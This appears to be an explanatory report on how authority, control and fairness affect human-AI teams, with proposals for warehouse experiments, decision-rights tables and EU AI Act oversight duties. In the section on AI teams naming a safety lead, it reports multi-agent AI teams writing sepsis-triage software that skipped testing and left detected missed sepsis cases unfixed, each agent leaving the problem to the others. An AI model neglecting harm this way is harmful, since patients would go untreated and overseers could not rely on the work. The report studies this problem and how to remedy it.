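The same paper notes that studies have found higher productivity under AI management when workers value its consistency, particularly if they expect a human manager to be biased. A warehouse with a history of favouritism may therefore gain more from automated task assignment than one with a trusted supervisor. But workers could reasonably consider a program less fair than a supervisor if it ignores things the supervisor knows about them.

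Workers who consider a process fairer can work harder only if their job allows it. The Alibaba pickers could walk faster, but a worker on a fixed-speed assembly line can't speed up. If pay depends on output, workers may already be working as hard as they want to, whatever they think of the process. Measuring only speed can also miss a drop in quality. *When an AI Judges Your Work*, a 2026 experiment, reportedly found that people produced more work when an AI assessed them, but of lower quality.

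Nearly all of this evidence on effort concerns workers under a manager or an assessor. In a team, a worker who slows down in protest also hurts a teammate, which may discourage the protest or turn the worker's resentment against the teammate. The Tetris experiment is the only one of these studies with such a teammate, and its players could not tell the allocator what they wanted. To find out whether people mind a machine's authority less when they can state their preferences first, researchers would have to vary both whether a person or a machine allocates the work and whether team members get that chance.

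## Whether control and fairness explain the effects

Changing who decides can alter both how people feel and how well their team performs, even if the feelings don't affect performance. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, describe the same problem in farming. Soil fumigants increase the oat harvest, and researchers want to know whether they do so by killing eelworms or in some other way. In a human-AI team, the change in who decides corresponds to the fumigant, and perceived control or fairness corresponds to the eelworms.

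### The equations

Researchers usually fit two equations. Let X be the arrangement (1 if the worker allocates the tasks, 0 if a program does), M the mediator, such as perceived control, and Y the outcome:

M = i₁ + aX + e₁

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM + e₂

The constants i₁ and i₂ are baselines, and e₁ and e₂ stand for everything else that affects each person's score. The number a is how much authority changes perceived control, and b is how much the outcome differs between people who are one point apart in perceived control under the same arrangement. The indirect effect is a × b, the direct effect is c′, and the total effect is ab + c′.

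In Tausch and Kluge's lollipop experiment, the indirect effect on satisfaction with the decision process through autonomy (ab) was 0.20 and the direct effect (c′) was 0.34, for a total of 0.54. The indirect effect is 37% of the total, but this share is meaningful only if the model's assumptions hold.

Researchers estimate the precision of an indirect effect with the bootstrap. A computer draws 151 people at random from the 151 participants, replacing each one before the next draw, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates a × b for that sample. Tausch and Kluge repeated this 5,000 times, and their 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.38. *The bright side and dark side of trust*, a study of franchise businesses, explains that the bootstrap suits indirect effects because their estimates often do not follow a bell curve, which the older Sobel test assumes. Even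 if the total effect were exactly 0.54, autonomy's share could be anywhere from 9% to 70% within this interval.

### What the estimate assumes

The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty that comes from sampling. For a × b to be a causal effect, four further conditions must hold, according to *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables*. Applied to authority and perceived control, they are:

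- No unmeasured factor influences both who has authority and how much control people feel.
- No unmeasured factor influences both who has authority and the outcome.
- No unmeasured factor influences both perceived control and the outcome.
- Authority does not change some other factor that influences both perceived control and the outcome.

Randomly assigning authority prevents other factors from influencing who has it. It does not randomise how much control people feel, so unmeasured factors can still affect both perceived control and the outcome.

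In this invented example, perceived control has no effect on satisfaction. Letting workers allocate the tasks makes them feel more in control, and it also raises their satisfaction by one point because they pick tasks they enjoy. Half the workers like the robot, which adds two points to their ratings of both satisfaction and perceived control.

| Who allocates | Likes the robot | Perceived control | Satisfaction |
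|---|---|---|---|
| Program | No | 2 | 3 |
| Program | Yes | 4 | 5 |
| Worker | No | 3 | 4 |
| Worker | Yes | 5 | 6 |

Authority raises perceived control by one point, so a = 1. Under either arrangement, people who feel two points more in control are also two points more satisfied, so b = 1. The estimated indirect effect is therefore 1, which is the entire effect of authority on satisfaction. A researcher would conclude that perceived control explains the whole effect, even though it has no influence on satisfaction. The bootstrap would not reveal the mistake, because resampling the same people does not remove the influence of liking the robot.

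Researchers could ask about liking beforehand and adjust for it, but they would have to think of every such factor and measure it well. The condition that authority changes no other relevant factor is also hard to meet. In the MIT experiments, giving the robot authority made the team faster, and a faster team might make people feel both more in control and more satisfied. Having a say also seems to make a process feel fairer, so researchers who study fairness alone must treat perceived control as a confounder that authority changes.

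*Indirect Effects of the Coping Power Intervention on Latent Suicidal Thoughts* notes that the usual equations also assume that one person's arrangement does not affect anyone else and that the mediator has the same effect under every arrangement. The mediator must also come before the outcome, but participants in the lollipop experiment rated both together. Rohrer, Hünermund and colleagues explain in *That's a lot to PROCESS! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models* that researchers cannot settle which came first by reversing the arrow between the mediator and the outcome and checking which model fits better.

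### What stood for authority in the lollipop experiment

Tausch and Kluge write that when a calculation needed a continuous variable, they replaced the randomly assigned group with participants' ratings of their own influence, from 1 to 5. These ratings were not randomly assigned, so using them would give up the main advantage of an experiment. A cheerful participant might give high ratings for influence, autonomy and satisfaction, which would distort even the estimate of the total effect.

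The published averages suggest that the autonomy model used group numbers rather than people's ratings of their influence. People who allocated the tasks rated their influence about 3.1 points higher than the others did. At 0.54 per point, they should have been about 1.7 points more satisfied with the process, but the gap was about 1 point. The figures fit much better if Tausch and Kluge numbered the groups 1 for management, 2 for the robot and 3 for the worker. Satisfaction was 1.06 points higher in the worker group than in the management group, or 0.53 per step, almost exactly the reported total effect.

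That numbering would keep the benefit of randomisation, but it places the robot group halfway between the other two, even though its members felt almost as little autonomy as the management group. Autonomy ratings rise sharply only in the worker group, so b would include some of the jump in satisfaction that the numbering doesn't account for. This would make b too large, and autonomy's true share could well be below 37%.

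Imai and colleagues note that even a randomised experiment cannot directly test the assumption about hidden factors. They recommend a sensitivity analysis, in which researchers calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to produce the indirect effect by itself. They measure its strength by the correlation it creates between e₁ and e₂. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a correlation of about 0.2 would be enough in the lollipop experiment. People's general tendency to give high or low ratings could easily create a correlation that large.

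### Rival explanations

At least five other mechanisms could explain some of the same results. Each would produce a pattern that distinguishes it from perceived control and fairness.

| Explanation | What to vary | Result if it is right | Result if control or fairness is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team speed | Who decides, with equally fast plans | Authority no longer matters | Authority still matters |
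| Relief from planning | The effort of choosing, from writing a plan to picking a ready-made one | People stop preferring the program once choosing is easy | People value a say even when it saves them no effort |
| Self-efficacy | Training, with the same person or program deciding | Training improves results, and authority adds little for people who already feel capable | Authority matters to capable people too |
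| Trust | The program's track record, with no change in workers' say | A good record makes people accept the program's authority | People still want a say or a fair procedure |
| A favourable result | Who gets the tasks they wanted, by lottery | Reactions depend on the tasks | Reactions differ even when people get the same tasks |

Speed is hard to rule out as an explanation because changing who allocates the work usually changes the allocation too. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) studied such a change at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where 95 analysts handled 1,405 legal cases against firms. Managers chose the cases for 39 analysts, and an algorithm chose them for the other 56. Analysts completed about 40% of all cases on time. The algorithm reduced that share by about 5 percentage points, although the evidence is borderline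 (p = 0.07).

The researchers had thought the algorithm might help by making workloads more equal and therefore fairer, but its effect did not depend on how unequal workloads were within a team. The match between cases and analysts explains the results better. Experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than others to get a complex case when managers assigned cases, but only 3 points more likely when the algorithm did. The algorithm reduced timely completion by about 9.5 points for complex cases and 1 point for simple ones, though the difference between these effects is also borderline.

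This is a weak test of fairness, because nobody asked the analysts how fair they found their workload. The number of cases per analyst also varied almost as much under the algorithm (a standard deviation of 5.4) as under the managers (5.7). If analysts judged fairness by counting cases, they had little reason to find the algorithm fairer.

Self-efficacy is hard to separate from perceived control because the same change can raise both. The Austrian factory workers felt both more competent and more in control when they allocated the tasks. If a statistical model includes only one of these feelings, its estimate of that feeling's effect may include some of the other's.

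How much people trust a decision-maker may affect how fair they find its decisions. Yurrita and colleagues found in a study of 223 people that participants' judgments of a decision-maker's ability and honesty depended on who made the decision, and that these judgments helped explain how fair participants found it. Beliefs about a teammate may also affect performance, even when nobody's authority changes. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports that teams with a supposed AI teammate performed worse than human-only teams, although a human expert was secretly controlling that teammate. The gap appeared in harder tasks but not in easy ones.

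People may also call a decision fair because they like what they got. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment on dividing tokens, ratings of the decisions depended mainly on participants' material interests and ideas of a fair division, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022).

### How much of the chain researchers have tested

No known experiment tests whether decision-making authority affects a team's performance through both perceived control and perceived fairness. The closest studies test only part of this explanation.

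| Study | What researchers varied | Perceived control | Perceived fairness | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gombolay and colleagues | Who allocated the tasks | Not measured | Not measured | Team's time |
| Tausch and Kluge | Who allocated the tasks | Measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Bai and colleagues | Who handed out the work | Not measured | Measured | Individual speed |
| Claure and colleagues | Supposed allocator and share of turns | Not measured | Measured | Team's score |
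| Chang and colleagues | The allocation rule | Not measured | Measured | Team's output |

Chang and colleagues' first cookie experiment was very small, but it illustrates why output and fairness should be measured separately. Teams completed an average of 24.55 cookies under the Efficient rule and 19.23 under the Fair rule, although participants rated the Fair rule slightly fairer.

One study did measure fairness before the outcome it was supposed to affect. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues had 382 people make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a human, an AI or a human advised by an AI evaluated their work, and the evaluation determined their pay. Workers who found an evaluation fairer were more motivated in the next round (coefficient 0.15).

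The study compared two AI managers. One cut average pay by 40% compared with human managers, with no detectable loss of perceived fairness or motivation. The other cut it by 60%, and perceived fairness fell by 0.41 and motivation by 0.14. The loss of fairness seems to account for little of the drop in motivation. If the coefficients are on comparable scales, multiplying the 0.41 drop in fairness by 0.15, the link between fairness and motivation, gives an indirect effect of about 0.06, less than half of the 0.14 drop. Under the harsher AI, that link was about 0.04, which would reduce the indirect effect to less than 0.02. The lower pay itself may have discouraged people.

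The study measured the motivation of people working alone, not their output. One of the four motivation questions was whether workers felt they had some choice about doing the task, so the measure of motivation overlapped with perceived control. The study therefore cannot show whether control and fairness have separate effects.

### Individual ratings and team performance

The missing evidence is easy to overlook because papers about one person and one AI often describe their outcomes in team terms. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers on human-AI teaming and related work in full. Of the 27 that studied one person with one AI, 14 used at least one team-level term for their outcomes, such as "team performance" or "coordination," as did 20 of the 23 papers on teams of several people. A reviewer who relied on these terms could combine evidence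 about a doctor who takes advice from an AI with evidence about a group of doctors and nurses who coordinate around an AI.

One person and an AI can be a team, and their joint accuracy is a reasonable measure of the team's performance, but one member's opinion of the team is not. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants imagined assessing loan applications with an AI or a human colleague and answered three questions about the team's performance. The researchers used these ratings only as a control variable, but a careless review could count them as evidence about performance even though no team had done any work.

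Shi and colleagues chose papers for their varied arrangements, so 14 of 27 is not an estimate for the whole field. They also classified outcomes by keyword, which cannot distinguish outcomes that researchers measured from those they only mentioned. When two coders classified the same paper's human arrangement, they initially agreed only about half the time. The audit is mainly a reason to check what each paper measured before combining its results with others.

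### An experiment that could test the proposal

A better experiment would change who decides without changing the plan. Warehouse teams, each with three workers and a robot, could spend two weeks under their usual arrangement and then six weeks under a new one. Researchers would randomly assign each team to one of eight arrangements, which combine three choices:

- *Who decides.* A worker or the scheduling program picks each day's plan from three ready-made ones. The program copies the choices of a similar team in which a worker decides, so both teams get the same plans.
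- *How good the plans are.* All three plans are close to the fastest possible, or all three are about 15% slower.
- *Whether workers have a voice.* In half the teams, workers can request a swap of two tasks that does not affect the team's speed. They know that a lottery will grant half of the requests.

Ready-made plans remove almost all the effort of planning, and copying the choices keeps speed and task shares equal. The lottery separates having a voice from getting one's way, but it might feel less respectful than a considered answer and so understate the value of being heard. Researchers would still need to measure self-efficacy and trust, and a follow-up study could vary training and the program's track record.

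Researchers should record output and errors from the work itself, and ask workers about control and fairness every week, before measuring the next week's output. They should also take all these measurements in the first two weeks. *Adjusting for Baseline Measurements of the Mediators and Outcome* recommends this as a fairly easy way to reduce bias from hidden factors. Teams should be at different sites where possible, because workers who hear that another team chooses its own plans may become less satisfied with theirs.

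If perceived control and fairness explain the effects, letting workers decide should increase their perceived control and output even when the plans are identical. Giving workers a voice should also increase perceived fairness and output, even among those whose requests lost the lottery. If output depends only on the quality of the plans, the direct explanation is better.

The experiment would still not randomise the feelings themselves. Small (2011), in *Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability*, describes a method that avoids treating the mediator as if it were random by using the way a treatment may change the mediator more for some kinds of people than for others. But the method assumes that the direct effect and the mediator's effect are the same for everyone. Experienced workers, for example, might also benefit from authority in ways that don't depend on these feelings, so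 a sensitivity analysis would still be necessary.

Everyone on a team works under the same arrangement, so the experiment's statistical power depends more on the number of teams than on the number of workers. The experiment needs about 31.4/d² teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal halves of the sample, at the 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would require about 350 teams. If output in the first two weeks has a correlation of 0.7 with later output, adjusting for this early output reduces the number to about 180. A reasonable target is 200 teams (600 workers), with 25 teams in each arrangement, to allow for dropouts.

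The Peruvian results suggest a similar scale. Ferreira and Cermeño León estimated an effect of 5 percentage points with a standard error of 2.6. They had 95 analysts and would have needed about 200 for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. The Alibaba warehouse experiment had 50 workers and lasted 15 days, according to Olin Blog.

A study of 200 teams would have about a 75% chance of detecting an indirect effect through perceived control, assuming that authority raises perceived control by half a standard deviation and that control has a correlation of 0.2 with output among teams under the same arrangement. Testing whether authority matters more when the plans are slow would take about four times as many teams, or roughly 700 even with the baseline data, if authority's effects under fast and slow plans differed by 0.3 standard deviations.

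## How to set authority relations explicitly, and what supports doing so

Employers can't wait for a study of 200 teams before deciding who plans shifts. In the meantime, they can sensibly write down who has the right to make each decision, so that everyone on the team knows before a disagreement starts.

The case for putting authority relations in writing is largely an inference. The experiments on planning, routing and handovers changed who held authority, and the researchers usually told participants who that was, so the results show how people respond to an arrangement they know about, but not what goes wrong when nobody has explained it. Two earlier results point in different directions. In Tausch and Kluge's lollipop experiment, about 40% of the people whose tasks a robot had allocated said that the company had decided, so people can be mistaken about who holds authority even after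 reading a description of it. But when Hemmer and colleagues hid the AI's role in choosing images from participants, accuracy and satisfaction did not detectably change.

A direct test would give two groups of teams the same decision rights but put those rights in writing for only one group. The test should include some disputes, because a written rule may make no difference when everyone agrees.

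### When authority, ability, responsibility and control come apart

*Towards a Dynamic Balance Between Humans and Automation* (2012), by Frank Flemisch and colleagues, offers a scheme for checking how people and automation share control, as a driver and an automated car do. The scheme covers authority, ability, responsibility and control, where control is the power to influence what happens. Ability makes control possible, authority permits it, and responsibility gives someone a reason to use it. The paper also separates the authority to control the car from the authority to change who controls it.

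The rule that authority, ability and responsibility should stay in proportion also applies to control. Suppose a shift lead is supposed to approve every change in a robot's route. The robot sets off eight seconds after proposing a change unless the shift lead objects, but the shift lead needs 20 seconds to look at the camera image and decide. If the robot hits a shelf, the manager will ask why the shift lead let it go. The shift lead had authority and responsibility on paper but lacked the ability to use that authority in time, so the robot's software had control. Giving the shift lead more authority would not help. The company could make the robot wait for an answer, or hold whoever chose the eight-second limit responsible for the collision.

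Tomašev and colleagues warn against the same situation in long chains of AI agents. They call it a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for an arrangement in which people have no meaningful control over the outcome and are there mainly to absorb the liability.

A mismatch between responsibility and authority can also create work when nothing goes wrong. A pilot who is responsible for the plane's speed while the automation sets it has to keep checking the automation. In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report for NASA, Johnson simulated airliners coming in to land under four ways of dividing the work and counted this extra monitoring separately. An employer can look for the same extra checking in a warehouse. If workers are responsible for cartons that the camera software has approved, many will inspect them again, and the software will save less time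 than expected.

### What happened when AI teams named a safety lead

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether stating who has authority over safety makes a team safer. Their teams consisted entirely of AI agents, so the results are only indirect evidence about teams that include people.

In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A project manager agent divided the job into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445.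 Each team had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

Teams generally favoured safety less than a single agent running on the same model did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams less often ran the finished software on real patient records. When they saw it miss sepsis cases, they were less likely to try to fix it, because the fault often lay outside their part of the job.

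The researchers tried several remedies. In some teams, the manager named one coding agent as *safety lead*, responsible for the whole system's safety and free to change any file. In others, the manager wrote a *safety document* for everyone before dividing up the work. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to an ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the five models. In the second task, recommending news articles, the safety score was the share of recommendations that were not misinformation.

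| Arrangement | Sepsis software | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent working alone | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The combination was the most reliable remedy. The gains mostly reflect a change of priorities rather than better software, since a team can catch more sepsis cases by treating more people at a higher cost.

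In some teams, every coding agent was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, even in another agent's part. This did not reliably close the gap. All eight agents had the duty and the permission to act, so the safety lead's advantage probably came from being the only one with both. Requiring agents to report safety concerns to the project manager didn't reliably help either. The manager could read the code but not edit it, so its authority depended on other agents to make the repair.

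To find out why the safety lead helped, the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The safety lead's gain on the sepsis task fell from 26.4 points to 6.4, while the document's gain barely changed. They infer that the lead made agents look for problems and act on them, and that the document made agents more cautious from the start. This analysis has the same weakness as the studies of perceived control, because nobody randomly assigned the testing and fixing. The language model that labelled these behaviours also had access to each team's final safety result, which could have influenced its labels despite instructions to ignore the result and quote evidence for every label.

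The safety lead alone made almost no difference to the news recommender, where agents in ordinary teams rarely noticed any harm. Someone named to such a role may need a written standard to know what to look for. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, the researchers placed an ethics lead outside the chain of command and gave it explicit authority over the team. With the oldest model, Opus 4.1, these teams wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent.

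People also leave problems to each other. John Darley and Bibb Latané showed in 1968 that bystanders were slower to report an emergency when they believed other people had noticed it too. This gives us reason to expect that naming one person as responsible would help a human-AI team as well. But the benefit could be smaller, because people notice problems outside their jobs and discuss them informally, whereas AI agents follow their assigned roles very closely.

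### Who takes the blame when nobody has stated the roles

If nobody has said who decides, people have to work it out after something goes wrong. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports four experiments on how they do this, with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants. One member was always a person, and the other was either an AI or a second employee. The story didn't indicate which member had caused the mistake. Participants then divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more responsibility for the person.

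People held a person more responsible for a mistake when the person's teammate was an AI rather than a human, even when they imagined themselves as that person. Participants rated their own responsibility at 47.8 with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one in the first experiment, and at 58.9 and 48.5 in the third. The pattern was similar when participants judged a stranger, and it hardly depended on whether the mistake was serious or just a filing error.

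The researchers explain this by perceived autonomy, meaning that people see an AI as working within limits others set and the human as free to question it. In the second experiment, participants assigned the person about 12 more points of responsibility when the teammate was an AI, and the researchers used a statistical model to attribute 5 of those points to perceived autonomy. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

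These judgments may be reasonable if the human is in charge. They become unfair when the AI holds authority, because people may still assume that the human could have stopped it. A written record of who had the right to decide would give the human a defence.

The experiments don't show whether such a record would change anyone's mind, because every version of the story left the roles unclear. The participants also risked nothing by accepting blame for an imaginary loan. An easy follow-up would add one sentence to the story saying that the AI had the final say, and test whether the person's share of the responsibility falls.

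### Google DeepMind's proposal for delegation

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose settling authority and responsibility each time a task passes from one person or AI agent to another. Their framework has roughly five steps:

1. **Divide the task.** The party that delegates keeps splitting the task until someone can check the result of each part.
2. **Agree on terms.** Both parties settle the role, the limits on resources, how often to report progress, and whether the recipient may only carry out instructions or may also set its own subgoals. The terms protect the recipient too, for instance by letting it renegotiate if circumstances change.
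3. **Grant permissions.** The recipient gets only the access that the task requires. If it passes part of the task on, it may pass on only the permissions needed for that part.
4. **Watch and reassign.** If the recipient falls behind, fails a check or stops responding, the delegating party can give the task to someone else.
5. **Check and close.** Someone verifies the result, and a separate process handles disputes.

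The response to a failed task depends mainly on whether the damage can be undone. Software may reassign a reversible task automatically, but if a critical and irreversible task fails, the work must stop or go to a person.

Long chains of delegation need a further rule, because a user can't inspect work that one agent delegates to another. At certain points in the chain, an agent would have to either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the user for new authority. An AI agent can't be held accountable the way a person can, so in practice the first option would require a company to accept the liability.

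Tomašev and colleagues propose this framework but do not test it in an experiment. Much of it, including competitive bidding and automatically enforced contracts, is better suited to software agents that have not worked together before than to colleagues in a warehouse. The researchers also accept that formal delegation is not worth the overhead for short, routine, low-stakes tasks, which would include asking a robot for a roll of tape. But the idea that defaults should depend on how reversible an action is is useful for any team.

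### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these choices compulsory for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the legal text as amended in July 2026, these systems must be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret their output correctly and stay alert to the danger of relying on them too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

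The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support." Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

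In Flemisch's terms, Article 14 is mainly about ability and control, while Article 26 adds authority. Together they rule out an overseer who can only watch. They do not specify how much time the overseer must have to respond, or what the system should do if no response comes. The overseer may be a manager, and although a worker whose tasks the system allocates must be informed about it, these two articles don't give that worker a say in the plan.

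None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. They were due to start in August, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July, just in time to postpone them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

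| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Supporting AI literacy among staff | 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the date for the AI literacy duty. Data Protection Report (2026) confirms that the duty, with small changes, still binds both the companies that supply AI systems and those that use them. A European warehouse must therefore already help its staff understand the AI they work with, but the Act does not yet require it to give anyone authority to overrule the AI.

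Annex III includes software that allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. A scheduling program that assigns tasks based on each worker's speed would probably count as high-risk, but one that considers only the size and weight of boxes probably would not.

### A decision-rights table for a warehouse team

The table below covers four decisions for a team with a worker, a robot, a scheduling program and a shift lead. The time limits are invented, and a real team would have to set its own by timing the work.

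| | Plan for the shift | Swapping tasks mid-shift | Damaged carton | Robot drives itself again after a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The program, with three ready-made plans | The worker or the program | The camera software | The robot's software |
| Who decides | The worker | The shift lead | The worker | The worker who is steering it |
| Who may override | The shift lead, before work starts | The worker, if a task hurts | The shift lead, until the truck leaves | The safety software, which can stop the robot |
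| Who must know | Everyone on the shift | The dispatcher and anyone whose tasks change | Customer service | Anyone in the aisle, through a light and a sound |
| Time limit | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | Until the pallet is ready to wrap | None |
| If nobody responds | The first plan takes effect | A worker's request takes effect, and a program's request lapses | The carton stays behind | The robot stays still |
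| How to object | Ask the shift lead for a swap | Ask the safety officer, who answers before the next shift | Ask a colleague for a second look | Keep the robot still and call a technician |

The worker picks from ready-made plans to avoid the planning effort that delayed the MIT teams. The robot stays still until the worker confirms the handover, so that neither can move off while the other is supposed to be steering. A doubtful carton stays behind because it can ship tomorrow, whereas getting a broken product back from a customer is expensive.

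Suppose the worker's wrists start to hurt at 2:10 p.m., and the worker asks the program to give the robot all the remaining heavy boxes. The program calculates that this would delay the truck by 12 minutes and proposes that the worker lift half of them instead. The shift lead has until 2:12 to choose but is on the phone, so the worker's request takes effect. The program then sends the dispatcher the new plan and the expected delay.

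At 2:20 the shift lead reads the message and wants the truck to leave on time. The worker may refuse a task that hurts, so the shift lead can't give the lifting back to them, but can bring over a colleague from packing. With the extra help, the truck leaves four minutes late.

The next day, the manager wants to know who was responsible for the delay. Blaming the worker would be unfair, because they used a right the team had agreed on. The decision belonged to the shift lead, who missed the time limit. But if the shift lead's job keeps them on the phone for half the afternoon, they couldn't answer within two minutes, and the manager should appoint a deputy or change the limit. Without the table, the program's plan would have stood, and the worker would have had to choose between lifting in pain and stopping without permission.

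### Where written rules can fail

Fixed rules can fit changing conditions badly, and very clear roles can create the gaps in responsibility they are meant to prevent. In the sepsis teams, each agent had a clearly defined part of the job, which is partly why nobody oversaw the whole. A decision-rights table therefore needs a default rule for decisions it doesn't list. For example, those decisions could go to the shift lead, and anyone on the team could stop the robot in the meantime.

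The shift lead could also have the right to suspend one of the rules when a storm or a broken conveyor makes it unworkable. The suspension should end automatically with the shift, so that an emergency measure doesn't become permanent unnoticed. If the team has to suspend the same rule five times in a month, it should rewrite the rule. But if rules change too easily, a task can keep moving between two members who are both barely suited to it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a waiting period before anyone can reassign the same task again.

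Formal authority also means little if the person who holds it has no time to use it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations preparing for the AI Act often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, but a chart shows only who may override a system. If the camera software sends the worker 40 doubtful cartons an hour and each needs a 90-second look, checking them all would take the whole hour. A worker who can spare 20 minutes can check about 13 properly and will probably approve the rest on reflex. The company should cap the number at 13 an hour and hold the others for a second person.

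It can then test whether the authority is real by sending a few cartons with known damage through the system each week and counting how many the worker catches. Someone should also press the stop button during normal work and time how long the system takes to stop. Tomašev and colleagues add that people stop reading approval requests when they come constantly. They would let low-risk decisions go through without interruption and ask for a written reason only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

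A team can also be satisfied with an unsafe arrangement. People may like a robot that never bothers them, so the arrangement would score well in a survey. But over time they may forget how to steer the robot by hand, because the software leaves them only the rare, difficult cases. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that the AI would otherwise do, to keep up their skills. In the warehouse, each worker could steer the robot for ten minutes a week. This would slow the work slightly, but it would also let the shift lead see who needs more practice.

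The company should also measure safety separately and give someone the authority to act on the results. It could ask a safety officer from outside the team to review near misses every week, and let that officer take the robot out of service without the shift lead's consent. The officer's bonus should not depend on trucks leaving on time. If near misses increase while the team's satisfaction stays high, the officer should stop the robot and find out why.
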